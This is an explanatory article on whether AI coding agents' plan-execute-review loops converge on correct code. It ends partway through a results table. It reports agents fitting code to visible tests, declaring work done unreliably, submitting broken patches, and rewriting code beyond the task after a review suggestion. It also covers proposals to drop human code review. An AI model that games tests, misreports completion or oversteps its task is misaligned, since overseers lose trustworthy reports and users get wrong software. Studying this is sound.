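# Do plan-execute-review loops in AI software agents converge on correct code?

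## How a plan-execute-review loop works, and three meanings of convergence

A plan-execute-review loop is a way to write software with AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. One model call, the planner, sets out the steps. Another, the executor, writes the code. A third, the reviewer, approves the code or returns it for revision, usually with a written critique describing what is wrong and what should change. The cycle repeats until the reviewer approves or a budget of rounds, time or money runs out.

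People who build and study these loops disagree about whether they reliably produce correct software. Some expect that enough rounds of review will produce it. Others think a loop works only if it includes an outside check, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a compiler error or a test result. There is also a case for discarding a failed attempt and restarting from the original task.

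*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, credits two 2023 systems, Self-Refine and Reflexion, with establishing the cycle of generating, critiquing and revising. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it. In Reflexion, a model writes itself a note about what went wrong before it tries again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reported that this loop raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, from 80% to 91%.

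By the summer of 2026 the practice had a name, loop engineering. Belcic and Stryker (2026), in *What is loop engineering?*, define it for IBM as the design of workflows that guide agents toward a user's goal with minimal human intervention. Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describes it as building a system that prompts the agent in place of the developer. He quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, as saying "My job is to write loops".

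A November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*, reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so many respondents' organisations must use both kinds of review. The survey's framing should be treated with some caution because its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

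### One task, from plan to approval

Suppose a hotel stores the periods when it is closed as date ranges, and a developer wants a function that merges overlapping ranges. Given 1–5 March and 3–8 March, the function should return 1–8 March. The developer supplies only this case as a test.

The planner returns a short plan: go through the list, and whenever a range begins before the previous one has ended, join the two. The executor writes this:

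```python
def merge_ranges(ranges):
    merged = []
    for start, end in ranges:
        if merged and start <= last_end:
            start, _ = merged.pop()   # overlap: reopen the previous range
        merged.append((start, end))
        last_end = end
    return merged
```

The developer's test passes, but the reviewer rightly rejects the code because the function only works if the ranges arrive in date order. Given 10–12 March followed by 1–5 March, it returns a range that starts on 10 March and ends on 5 March. The reviewer recommends sorting the list first, so the executor changes `in ranges` to `in sorted(ranges)`. The test still passes, the function now handles the reviewer's example correctly, and the reviewer approves the code.

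The approved function is still wrong. Given 1–10 March and 2–4 March, it should return 1–10 March, because the shorter range lies inside the longer one. Instead it uses the second range's end date and returns 1–4 March, so the hotel will take bookings for six days when it is closed. The fix is one more line inside the `if` that keeps the later of the two end dates. The plan did not mention this case, the test does not cover it, and the critique was about something else. A false approval is one where the output is wrong, as it is here.

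Real loops look much like this one. *Agents with Feelings?* (Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed, 2026) uses a simple one to test whether giving agents personalities changes how well they program. A planner writes one plan, an implementer writes the code, and the system runs the code against public tests. The reviewer then sees either a notice that all the tests passed or the first failing test, with the expected and actual outputs, and answers ACCEPT or REVISE with comments. After three revision rounds, the system returns the latest version even if the reviewer has not accepted it. Private tests, which none of the agents sees, determine the grade.

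Other designs put the review in different places. The workflow in *Adversarial Review* (2026) runs the review loop once on the plan and again on the code, and forbids implementation until a reviewer, a critic and the main agent all agree on the plan. Its reviewers have no memory between rounds, so the system has to give each new one the full context. Claude Code's `/goal` command is simpler and has no separate planner. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user states a completion condition, and after each turn a small, fast model reads the conversation and returns one of three verdicts (not yet met, met, or impossible) with a short reason, which guides the next turn. This evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it has no test results unless the working agent ran the tests.

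The executor usually runs a smaller loop of its own. In *Plan-Act-Observe Loop*, Osmani explains that a coding agent ordinarily reads the task and picks an approach, edits files, looks at the compiler output or test results, and repeats. So a modern executor may have run its code many times before any reviewer sees it.

### What the executor gets back

Feedback in these loops comes in three broad kinds. A bare verdict shows that something is wrong but not what. A critique can identify the fault and the remedy, as the one about sorting did, but it is a model's opinion and may be mistaken. A compiler or test result records what happened when the code ran, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to try. If the developer had tested the nested ranges, the executor would have received "expected 1–10 March, got 1–4 March", and the fix would have been easy to find.

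Experiments can vary these kinds separately. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave a model the same faulty program with different reports attached. One report contained only pass or fail. Another, called a trace, listed the number of tests passed and up to three failures. A control report contained neutral text of exactly the same length, to rule out an effect of length alone. A test result is hard evidence only about the exact version of the code that produced it, and they also tried stale traces, which describe an earlier version. In one case, a revision had corrected a shift value from 12 to 4. The executor then received a failure report from the old version as if it were new, and the next revision changed the value back to 12.

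Shinn and colleagues also tested their loop with parts removed, on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With tests but no written reflection on the failures it still solved 60%, with reflection but no tests it solved 52%, and with both it solved 68%. Eight points is only four problems here, so any one of these gaps is weak evidence. They attribute the drop to 52% to the agent being unable to tell, without tests, that its code was already right, so it kept making harmful edits instead of stopping early.

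### Halting, settling and correctness

In mathematics, a sequence converges when its terms get closer and closer to a limit. People who say that a coding loop "converges" may mean that the loop halts, either on approval or when the budget runs out; that the code settles, so it no longer changes from one round to the next; or that the code is correct, meaning it does what the developer asked.

A cap on the number of rounds guarantees that a loop halts. But it can halt on wrong code, as the hotel's did, and Shinn and colleagues measured how often this happened in their loop, Reflexion, which stops when the code passes tests that the model wrote for itself. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the Python solutions that passed those tests were wrong. On MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks, the figure was 16.3%, and the loop did slightly worse than a single attempt by GPT-4, at 77.1% against 80.1%.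 Better tests help, but even a developer's own tests do not remove the problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems-programming tasks with visible tests to work against. The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower.

Comparing consecutive drafts shows whether a loop has settled. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a method that converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the cosine distance between consecutive drafts. When the distance stays small, the text has stopped changing. The method also checks a separate quality score before stopping, because "a fast convergence is not the same as a good convergence". The paper deals with written answers, and for code the distance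 is an even weaker guide to correctness. Adding the missing line to `merge_ranges` is a tiny edit that makes a wrong function correct, while renaming every variable changes most of the text without affecting what the function does. If the hotel's approved function went through ten more rounds with the same reviewer, it might well come back identical each time and still lose six days in March.

A loop can also halt before its code settles, for example when it hits its cap in the middle of a rewrite. If the reviewer keeps objecting and the executor keeps returning the same file, the code has settled but the loop is still running.

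A loop can produce correct code well before it stops, and then lose it. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step an agent took and later ran hidden tests on each distinct version. Their agents work without a separate reviewer, but the measurement applies to any loop. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from real Python projects, Claude Haiku 5.5 first had a correct patch at a median of step 9 in the runs it solved, then continued for a median of 10 more steps. Agents spent most of this extra time checking, which was usually harmless. GPT-6 Luna kept its correct patch to the end in 88% of the runs that reached one. In 8% it broke the patch and repaired it, and in 4% it broke the patch and submitted the broken version. Across all the settings in the paper's tables, agents broke a correct patch and submitted the broken version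 in 1–8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch.

Nothing inside the loop shows when the code has become correct. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of fifty loops in use, concludes that a model's unaided judgment that it has finished is unreliable. Osmani favours using a separate reviewer but says that even then "done" is "a claim and not a proof".

A developer wants the loop to stop while the code is correct. Let $A = 1$ if the loop accepts a version as finished and $Y = 1$ if that version is correct. Gao and colleagues call $P(A=1, Y=1)$, taken over all runs, sound completion. It falls when the reviewer approves wrong code and also when it rejects correct code. A very strict reviewer can push the error rate among accepted versions, $P(Y=0 \mid A=1)$, towards zero by rejecting almost everything, but the loop would then deliver very little software.

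### How experiments measure correctness

All of this assumes we can tell whether $Y$ is 1. For a mathematics problem, experimenters compare the final answer with a reference answer. For code, they usually run hidden tests. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks take a problem that a project's developers have already fixed, give the agent a description of the problem and the repository as it stood before the fix, and grade the agent's patch with tests from the original change. Some of these tests fail before the fix and must pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing, to catch patches that break something else. The tests stay hidden because an agent that can see them can write code to fit them, as the SpecBench results suggest.

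Hidden tests are still an imperfect measure of correctness, because some are too weak and others are too strict. A hidden suite for `merge_ranges` that included overlapping and out-of-order ranges, but no nested ones, would pass the faulty function. A test that is too strict fails code that does everything the developer asked. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework, in which a date picker crashes when it receives an enormous year. The hidden test requires the repaired code to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which is not in the problem description, so a fix that stops the crash and returns the submitted values fails.

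Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and tests of every task in SWE-bench Verified, and both models flagged the tests for 117 of the 500 tasks (23%) as too strict. The 30 best entries on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches, 61% passed. Some of these will have passed only because the new tests were too lenient, since 29% of failed patches also passed when tests were loosened on tasks that neither model had flagged. The difference is still large, and it suggests that many of the patches recorded as failures were acceptable fixes.

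When a study compares two loops on the same tasks, part of this error cancels because the same tests grade both loops. Less of it cancels when the study follows one piece of code through several rounds. If a revision swaps one acceptable return value for another, a strict test can go from pass to fail, and the revision is wrongly counted as breaking working code. A weak test can also miss a bug that a revision introduced, so the code passes both before and after the change.

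## The view that repeated review leads to correct code

The simplest argument for these loops is that each review improves the code a little, so enough reviews should make it correct. *P17* (2025), one practitioner's rule for AI agents, calls for four or five review passes until the work "converges", and compares the process to training a neural network. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a product of about a million lines of code, none of them written by hand. The coding agent, Codex, submits its work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that need approval before they join the project. It reviews its own changes, asks other agents for more reviews, responds to the comments and repeats this "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". Human review is optional. Lopopolo accepts that some mistakes will get through because, when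 agents write this much code, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

The argument for this view has four steps. Judging code is easier than writing it, so a model can find faults in code it couldn't have got right the first time. A fresh reader notices what the author missed. Each correction the executor accepts removes a defect. Since a program has a finite number of defects, repeated review eventually removes them all.

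### Finding faults in finished code

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue for the first step in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, drawing on their work on OpenAI's code reviewer. They argue that writing a correct change "often requires broad search and many tokens", whereas showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a suspicion and a targeted check. For example, anyone who suspects that the hotel function mishandles nested ranges can prove it with a single input, without knowing how to write the function correctly.

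They tested this on bugs in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, varying how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could spend looking for them. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs. But the test set contains only bugs already noticed, so it can't show how many bugs all the reviewers miss. When the budget shrank, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on Codex's code than on human code, and in a loop the reviewer mostly sees Codex's code.

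A reviewer can reject the function after finding one counterexample, but can safely approve it only if none exist. The ease of finding a fault is therefore a much better reason to trust the reviewer's rejections than its approvals.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is the best-known advocate of using a reviewer that hasn't seen the coder's context. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58% of them severe, and that review worked best when the two agents shared no context. Yan suggests that a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work backwards from the code, so it may question something the coder took for granted. Yan adds that models reason less well as their context fills up, which puts a coder that has been working for hours at a disadvantage.

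A reviewer with a fresh context still has the same training as the coder, though, so it may share the coder's blind spots. Yan thinks this matters little because training is now so good. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) is less confident, because in paddo's own logs a different model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. Another review by Claude might have found some of these bugs too, so the logs don't show how much the change of model helped.

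### Whether the defects run out

The clearest figures on how quickly a reviewer stops finding things to change come from a study of household chores, *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025). It used 100 episodes from a dataset of people carrying out chores by remote control. The recorded action sequences contain mistakes, such as switching a microwave off before it is on. One model, the judge, marked actions to remove and steps that were missing. A second model applied the changes, and the cycle repeated until the judge marked nothing further or five rounds had passed. 62% of the sequences had reached their final form after one round, 89% after two, and 96.5% after three.

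These percentages count a sequence as finished when the judge raised nothing new, and the study's other results show that this could happen with many errors left. Even with repeated rounds, DeepSeek-R1 as the judge flagged only 62–68% of the errors that human annotators had marked. Gemini 2.5 flagged 84–89%. The judges also objected to correct actions. In one plan for setting a table, the person picks up a plate, puts it down, and then picks up a second plate. A judge marked the second pickup for removal as a repetition.

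Plans like these are also easier to revise than code, because many of their faults are unnecessary steps, and deleting a step is less likely to cause problems elsewhere than rewriting part of a program.

Hariharan and colleagues give the idea that defects run out a mathematical form. Let $E_k$ be the expected number of errors after $k$ rounds. They assume that a round adds no errors on average:

$$E_{k+1} \le E_k$$

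From this they conclude that there is some fixed $\delta > 0$ for which

$$E_{k+1} \le (1-\delta)E_k$$

If that were true, the number of errors would shrink towards zero. With $\delta = 0.5$, ten errors would become fewer than one after four rounds. But the second inequality doesn't follow from the first. A judge that never reports an error satisfies the first, and all ten errors remain. A judge that can recognise seven of the ten errors will get the count down to three and then report no more, which the loop can't distinguish from the code being correct.

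With code, the objections may not stop so quickly. Yan says that Cognition's loop often runs through several cycles, "finding new bugs each time", and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds in a night. Bugs found in late rounds were either there from the start, which would mean that each review misses a lot, or introduced by fixes for earlier bugs.

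Reviewers can also get worse as a review goes on. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, assembled 2,269 review tasks from pull requests that human developers had revised in response to comments. At each round, a model had to find the defects and label each one as new, open, resolved or reopened. Performance fell as the number of rounds grew, because the models forgot earlier defects and confused old problems with new ones. The models received the whole earlier discussion, so the result applies mainly to reviewers that keep their history. Yan's fresh reviewer avoids the confusion, but it also has no record of objections the team has already considered and dismissed.

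### Two experiments with code

SWE-Review (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports the largest gains. The figures here come from *SWE-Review and the Closed-Loop Imperative*, a blog post about the study. The reviewer is an agent that receives a reported problem, the repository and an AI-written pull request. It explores the code, accepts the change or requests another version, and writes a diagnosis to guide the revision. The benchmark contains 1,384 pull requests that three models wrote for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The loop raised the share of problems solved for all three:

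| Coding model | Solved before review | Solved after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 50.9% | 68.8% |
| GLM-5 | 72.2% | 75.4% |

The reviewer correctly accepted or rejected 89.4% of the weakest model's pull requests, but only 27.5% of these changes were correct, so rejecting everything would have been right 72.5% of the time. A more limited reviewer, which saw the change and some surrounding code but couldn't explore the repository, was right about 65–70% of the time, slightly worse than rejecting everything. Revision after its comments still raised the share solved to 44.1%, compared with 52.6% with the exploring reviewer. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from giving a weak coder another try.

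The gain also depends on the reviewer. When a small, 8-billion-parameter model reviewed the same coder's work, the loop solved 38.4% within five attempts. When the same reviewer instead selected from up to 16 candidates, 32.3% were solved, so revision worked better than selection in this case.

Qiu and Gill's *Adversarial Review* adds a critic that checks the reviewer's findings. The two exchange comments until they agree, and the main agent edits the code only after that. The new version then gets a new review. Qiu and Gill tested this on 105 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The model solved 77% of the problems without any review, and the same share when it criticised its own code or had one separate reviewer. With two separate reviewers, it solved 75%. MARS, a system in which three reviewers report to a fourth, reached 82%, and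 the reviewer and critic reached 87%.

Qiu and Gill attribute the improvement to the exchange between reviewer and critic. But the versions with one or two separate reviewers allowed only a single edit, while MARS and the reviewer-critic pair could review the code again after changing it. Repetition may therefore explain part of the improvement, which would support the view that more rounds help. The results give less support to the idea that a fresh reader helps, since one review by a separate copy of the same model, followed by one edit, made almost no difference.

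On SWE-bench Verified, the reviewer-critic pair raised Claude Code's score from 71.6% to 75.2%, or 18 more problems out of 500, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. One of them was a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, where clearing a chart also lost its label settings. Without review, the agent wrote 45 lines to restore the settings afterwards and failed the hidden tests. With review, the reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic caught it. The final patch of about 20 lines removed the reset that had destroyed the settings, and it passed.

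GLM-5's gain of 3.2 points in SWE-Review is about the same size. Strong coders leave less for a reviewer to fix. If Aggarwal and Hu are right that nearly a quarter of these problems have tests that are too strict, review cannot fix some of the remaining failures.

### How much to leave to the agents

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) wants teams to stop requiring human review for most changes. Teams review code to find defects, keep to a common style, share knowledge and stay aware of each other's work, and Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all of these purposes more cheaply. Monperrus calls it "a dead end" to let agents write the code while still requiring people to review it, because people approve agents' code when it looks right and the tests pass, and the review queue grows as the agents get faster. Developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their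 working hours on review.

Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code instead, and call in a person when the agent reports uncertainty or the change exceeds a set level of risk. People would also review new architecture, regulated code for which somebody must be legally accountable, and changes that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". That last category could cover a lot of commercial software.

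Monperrus argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. Some of that research found that human reviewers mostly comment on style and seldom catch deep bugs, so a loop could review as well as they do and still produce incorrect code. The benchmark evidence, that agents solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, is mainly about writing code rather than reviewing it. Monperrus also concedes that an unsure person will usually say so, while an unsure model may approve the code without comment, and that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. The paper proposes requiring agreement among several independent reviewers, possibly different models, and training reviewers to admit uncertainty. But a reviewer that is confident and wrong will not refer the code to anyone else.

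Companies that build coding agents are generally more cautious. The review tool in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) looks for bugs but doesn't approve changes, because "that's still a human call". By October, Osmani, Lunt and Wang were aiming to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reversed changes (*How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026). In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), they say Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before a person looks. Cognition has Devin fix each finding until the review comes back clean, but adds that "a clean review alone often isn't enough" because engineers want to see the change tested. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

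Lopopolo's team goes further by often letting its agents merge their own work. But the agents also run the application, read its logs and record videos of a bug before and after the fix, so their success isn't evidence that review alone leads to correct code. Lopopolo warns that the results depend heavily on this tooling and shouldn't be expected elsewhere without a similar investment.

### What has to be true

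Repeated review works only if false approvals are rare, because an approval ends the loop. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of wrong programs, and the executor repairs 30% of those it gets back and never breaks anything. Out of 100 wrong programs, the reviewer approves 20 in the first round. The executor repairs 24 of the other 80, and the remaining 56 go back for review still wrong. If the same rates hold in every round and the reviewer approves every repaired program, the loop eventually produces about 55 correct programs and 45 wrong ones, and allowing more rounds doesn't improve this. These rates are invented, but they show that a reviewer that is right most of the time can still approve a lot of bad code if it reviews the same programs repeatedly.

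Commercial reviewers may be poorly tuned for this job. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a modest loss of recall to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments that maximise

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that a comment is correct, $S$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ is the effort a person spends checking it, and $F$ is the harm from a false alarm. This makes sense when a person reads every comment. In an unattended loop no person spends that effort, and a missed bug may end the loop, so it would make sense to accept more false alarms.

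Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily prevent false approvals either. Qiu and Gill also compared their agents' comments on 100 real pull requests with those of the human reviewers. In one case the critic raised a genuine bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The pair had the lowest F1 score of the four methods, 0.457. F1 penalises both missed problems and unfounded comments. After Qiu and Gill instructed the reviewer to answer objections with evidence from the code, the score rose to 0.533, the highest. They had diagnosed the problem on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on new code.

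For repeated review to lead to correct code, revisions must also introduce few new errors. One SWE-bench task required adding an option for writing tables to Astropy, an astronomy library. Claude Code solved it in 24 lines without review. With the reviewer-critic pair, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the separate function for reading tables, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The agent rewrote the table-reading code too and failed the hidden tests.

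Finally, the executor needs usable critiques, and it must be able to judge when to ignore one. Yan says the executor must weigh the reviewer's findings against the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions, or it may go in circles, disobey the user or take on work that nobody asked for. Yan found that current models make reasonable decisions about this with some dedicated prompting. The reviewer can't easily make these decisions for the executor, because the clean context that helps it find bugs also leaves out what the user asked for.

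## The view that a loop needs a check from outside the model

People who think a loop needs an outside check argue that a reviewer and an executor can't settle a disagreement about whether code is wrong if both are language models reading the same task description and file. In their view, the reviewer's critique is a second opinion from much the same source as the first, while a failing test is a counterexample that the executor can't argue away.

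### Opinion and information

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, base the argument on a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Applied to code, let $W$ be what the user wants, $C$ the code, and $K$ a critique from a reviewer that sees only the code and knows nothing else about the user's wishes. Then

$$I(W;K) \le I(W;C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The critique can't contain more information about what the user wants than the code already did. Suppose the hotel from the earlier example also wants to merge closures on consecutive days, such as 1–5 March and 6–8 March, but nobody wrote this down. However carefully the reviewer reads `merge_ranges`, it won't find out.

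Kumar and colleagues measured what happens when a model revises text on the advice of a reviewer that sees the text but not the instructions. The tasks were pieces of writing with constraints that a program can check. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%, and the loss grew with each round. The share reached 87% when the model was told to revise without a critique, and 90% when it was given an accurate list of the constraints it had failed. When the reviewer saw the user's request but not the constraints, the share fell nearly as much as when it saw neither. This is a reason to be cautious about reviewers like Cognition's, which work without the user's instructions, though it is usually easier to infer the purpose of code from reading it than to infer a paragraph's word limit.

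Most reviewers do see the task, and the inequality proves much less about them because it limits information, not reasoning. The task and the code together determine that the hotel function fails on nested ranges, so a reviewer can work this out without any new information. By the same measure, running the function adds no information either, because the code and the input determine the output. But running it replaces a model's guess about the output with the actual output. A test also contains an expected result, which may come from somebody who knows what the user wants.

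The more practical worry is the one about shared blind spots. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, though not code. They measured how much a reviewer improves on the solver:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers the reviewer accepts are right, the gain from review is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. Better solvers were also more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family.

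This result supports the worry about a model reviewing its own work. But it also shows that a reviewer from another model family can help without an outside check, so the similarity between the reviewer and the model that wrote the code is a matter of degree.

### GPT-4 and school arithmetic

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. On 200 school-arithmetic problems, GPT-4 got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of revision and 178 after two. When the researchers used the answer key to decide which answers to revise, GPT-4 finished with 195 right.

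In that second procedure, GPT-4 revised only the answers that were already wrong, so its score couldn't fall. It left the 191 correct answers alone and fixed four of the other nine. In practice, though, anyone who has the key doesn't need the model's answers. Without the key, GPT-4 reviewed all 200 answers and had eight fewer correct after the first round. It must therefore have changed at least eight correct answers to wrong ones, and more if it fixed any. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their own reasoning was right. They point out that several earlier successes, including Reflexion's on question answering, had also relied on an answer key in this way.

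The wording of the review request explains part of the damage. The instruction to "find problems with your answer" suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried several wordings with GPT-4-Turbo, which started with 183 correct answers out of 200. A request to report any serious problems lowered this to 176 after one round, while a request to verify the answer and explain lowered it only to 182. Careful wording can therefore avoid most of the harm, but none of the wordings they tried improved the score.

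Huang and colleagues also found a problem in a Self-Refine experiment where a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The original instructions didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them, but the feedback did. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the words in its first answer, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Similarly, if the reviewer in a coding loop is given a requirement that the executor wasn't, review will seem to improve the code when a better first prompt might have worked as well.

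*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no fair demonstration that a model could improve its answers on general tasks using only its own prompted feedback. The exceptions were tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, such as the results of running code, or after large-scale training in self-correction.

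Kamoi and colleagues argue that the weak step is writing the critique, since models could generally fix a mistake once they had reliable feedback about it. This conflicts with the first premise of the case for repeated review, that judging code is easier than writing it, which they think is true only for some tasks.

### What has changed since

Since these experiments, researchers have trained some models specifically to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods for this, SCoRe and S²R, which use reinforcement learning. Many reasoning models also check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that this checking is why the newer models gain so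 little from another round of it.

Loops without an outside check have also had some positive results. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts repaired more answers than they broke. But as the rounds went on, the models got worse at recognising the correct answers still in the loop. This may partly be a selection effect, because the correct answers that are easiest to recognise leave the loop early.

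Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, found that models revising without outside feedback switched back and forth between answers, even on simple factual questions. Repeating the question reduced the problem, which suggests that the request to review had partly drawn the models' attention away from the question.

Almost every new system surveyed by Chen and colleagues bases its critique on something external, such as running the code or looking up a source, rather than on the model's unaided opinion. They call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". They rank the signals from formal verifiers, which can prove that a result is right, down to a model's assessment of itself, and observe that systems with stronger signals have improved more. The outside check can be ordinary software. For example, the business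 agent in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) uses LibreOffice, a free office suite, to recalculate its results.

### Five attempts with error messages

For code, the obvious outside check is to run the program. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, April 2026) tested this with seven models from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote a function, and the system ran the benchmark's tests on it. If the function failed, the model received the task, its code and the error message, and tried again. The loop stopped when the tests passed or after five attempts.

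The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first four columns cover HumanEval's 164 problems, and the last covers 257 problems from MBPP.

| Model | First attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | MBPP, first attempt → after 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 → 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 → 90.7 |
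| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 → 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 → 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 → 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 → 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 → 92.2 |

Every model improved, and most of the gain came from the first two repairs. But the scores could not have fallen, for the same reason that GPT-4's could not fall when the experimenters used the answer key. Code went back for repair only if it failed the same tests used to grade it, and the loop stopped as soon as it passed. A function that passed the tests but failed on other inputs would count as solved.

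Some repairs also had little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro's initial HumanEval score was low partly because its reasoning text sometimes prevented the system from extracting its code. In a smaller trial on 50 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 16%, and Arimbur attributes the initial 0% partly to the required input and output format.

Repair rates varied widely with the type of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the code refers to something undefined, and about 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where the code runs but returns the wrong answer. A name error identifies the faulty word, while an assertion error leaves the model to work out which part of its logic is wrong. Assertion errors were also the most common kind for every model. The feedback therefore worked less well on faults like the hotel's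 than on faults that any Python interpreter would report.

Arimbur also compared repair with resampling, in which the model makes five independent attempts and succeeds if any of them passes. Resampling did better for the smallest model (79.9% against 76.8%). Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), and Qwen3 solved 92.7% either way. The resampled attempts used a more random setting for generating text, so these differences may not come only from the choice of method.

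Repair used fewer tokens than resampling in all four cases, and less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B, largely because the repair loop stopped when it succeeded. Arimbur's counts imply that the 70B model wrote about 236 programs in the repair loop and 820 when it made five attempts at every problem. Each repaired program used more tokens than each fresh one, so resampling might well have used fewer tokens overall if it had also stopped at the first program that passed.

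### Whether the error message helps

Arimbur's loop gave the model both another try and information about what had gone wrong. To separate these effects, an experiment needs a placebo, meaning a retry with a message that looks similar but has no useful content.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports a June 2026 experiment with three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered 290 cases in which a model had already failed a task eight times. The models solved 26 of these when shown their failing code with facts from the failed tests, and 11 when shown the code with generic advice in the same layout. This suggests that the content of the feedback mattered, although fresh attempts with no feedback also solved 26.

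A month later, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a more elaborate way of using errors. A controller learned from past failures which kind of repair to request and wrote a prompt containing the real error information. One placebo prompt kept the task and the layout but replaced the error information with empty text. A second placebo contained plausible errors from a different task. In a fourth condition, the controller used the real errors but stopped learning during the run.

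İşcan also tried putting the information into the model's weights instead of its prompt, by training a small add-on called an adapter on 1,964 examples of a task, a failing program and its error. The placebo adapter had the same errors, but shuffled so that they belonged to the wrong tasks. Each condition had four attempts at the same 40 hard Python tasks:

| Where the error information went | Condition | Tasks passing visible tests |
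|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Real errors, controller still learning | 10 |
| Prompt | Same layout, no error information | 12 |
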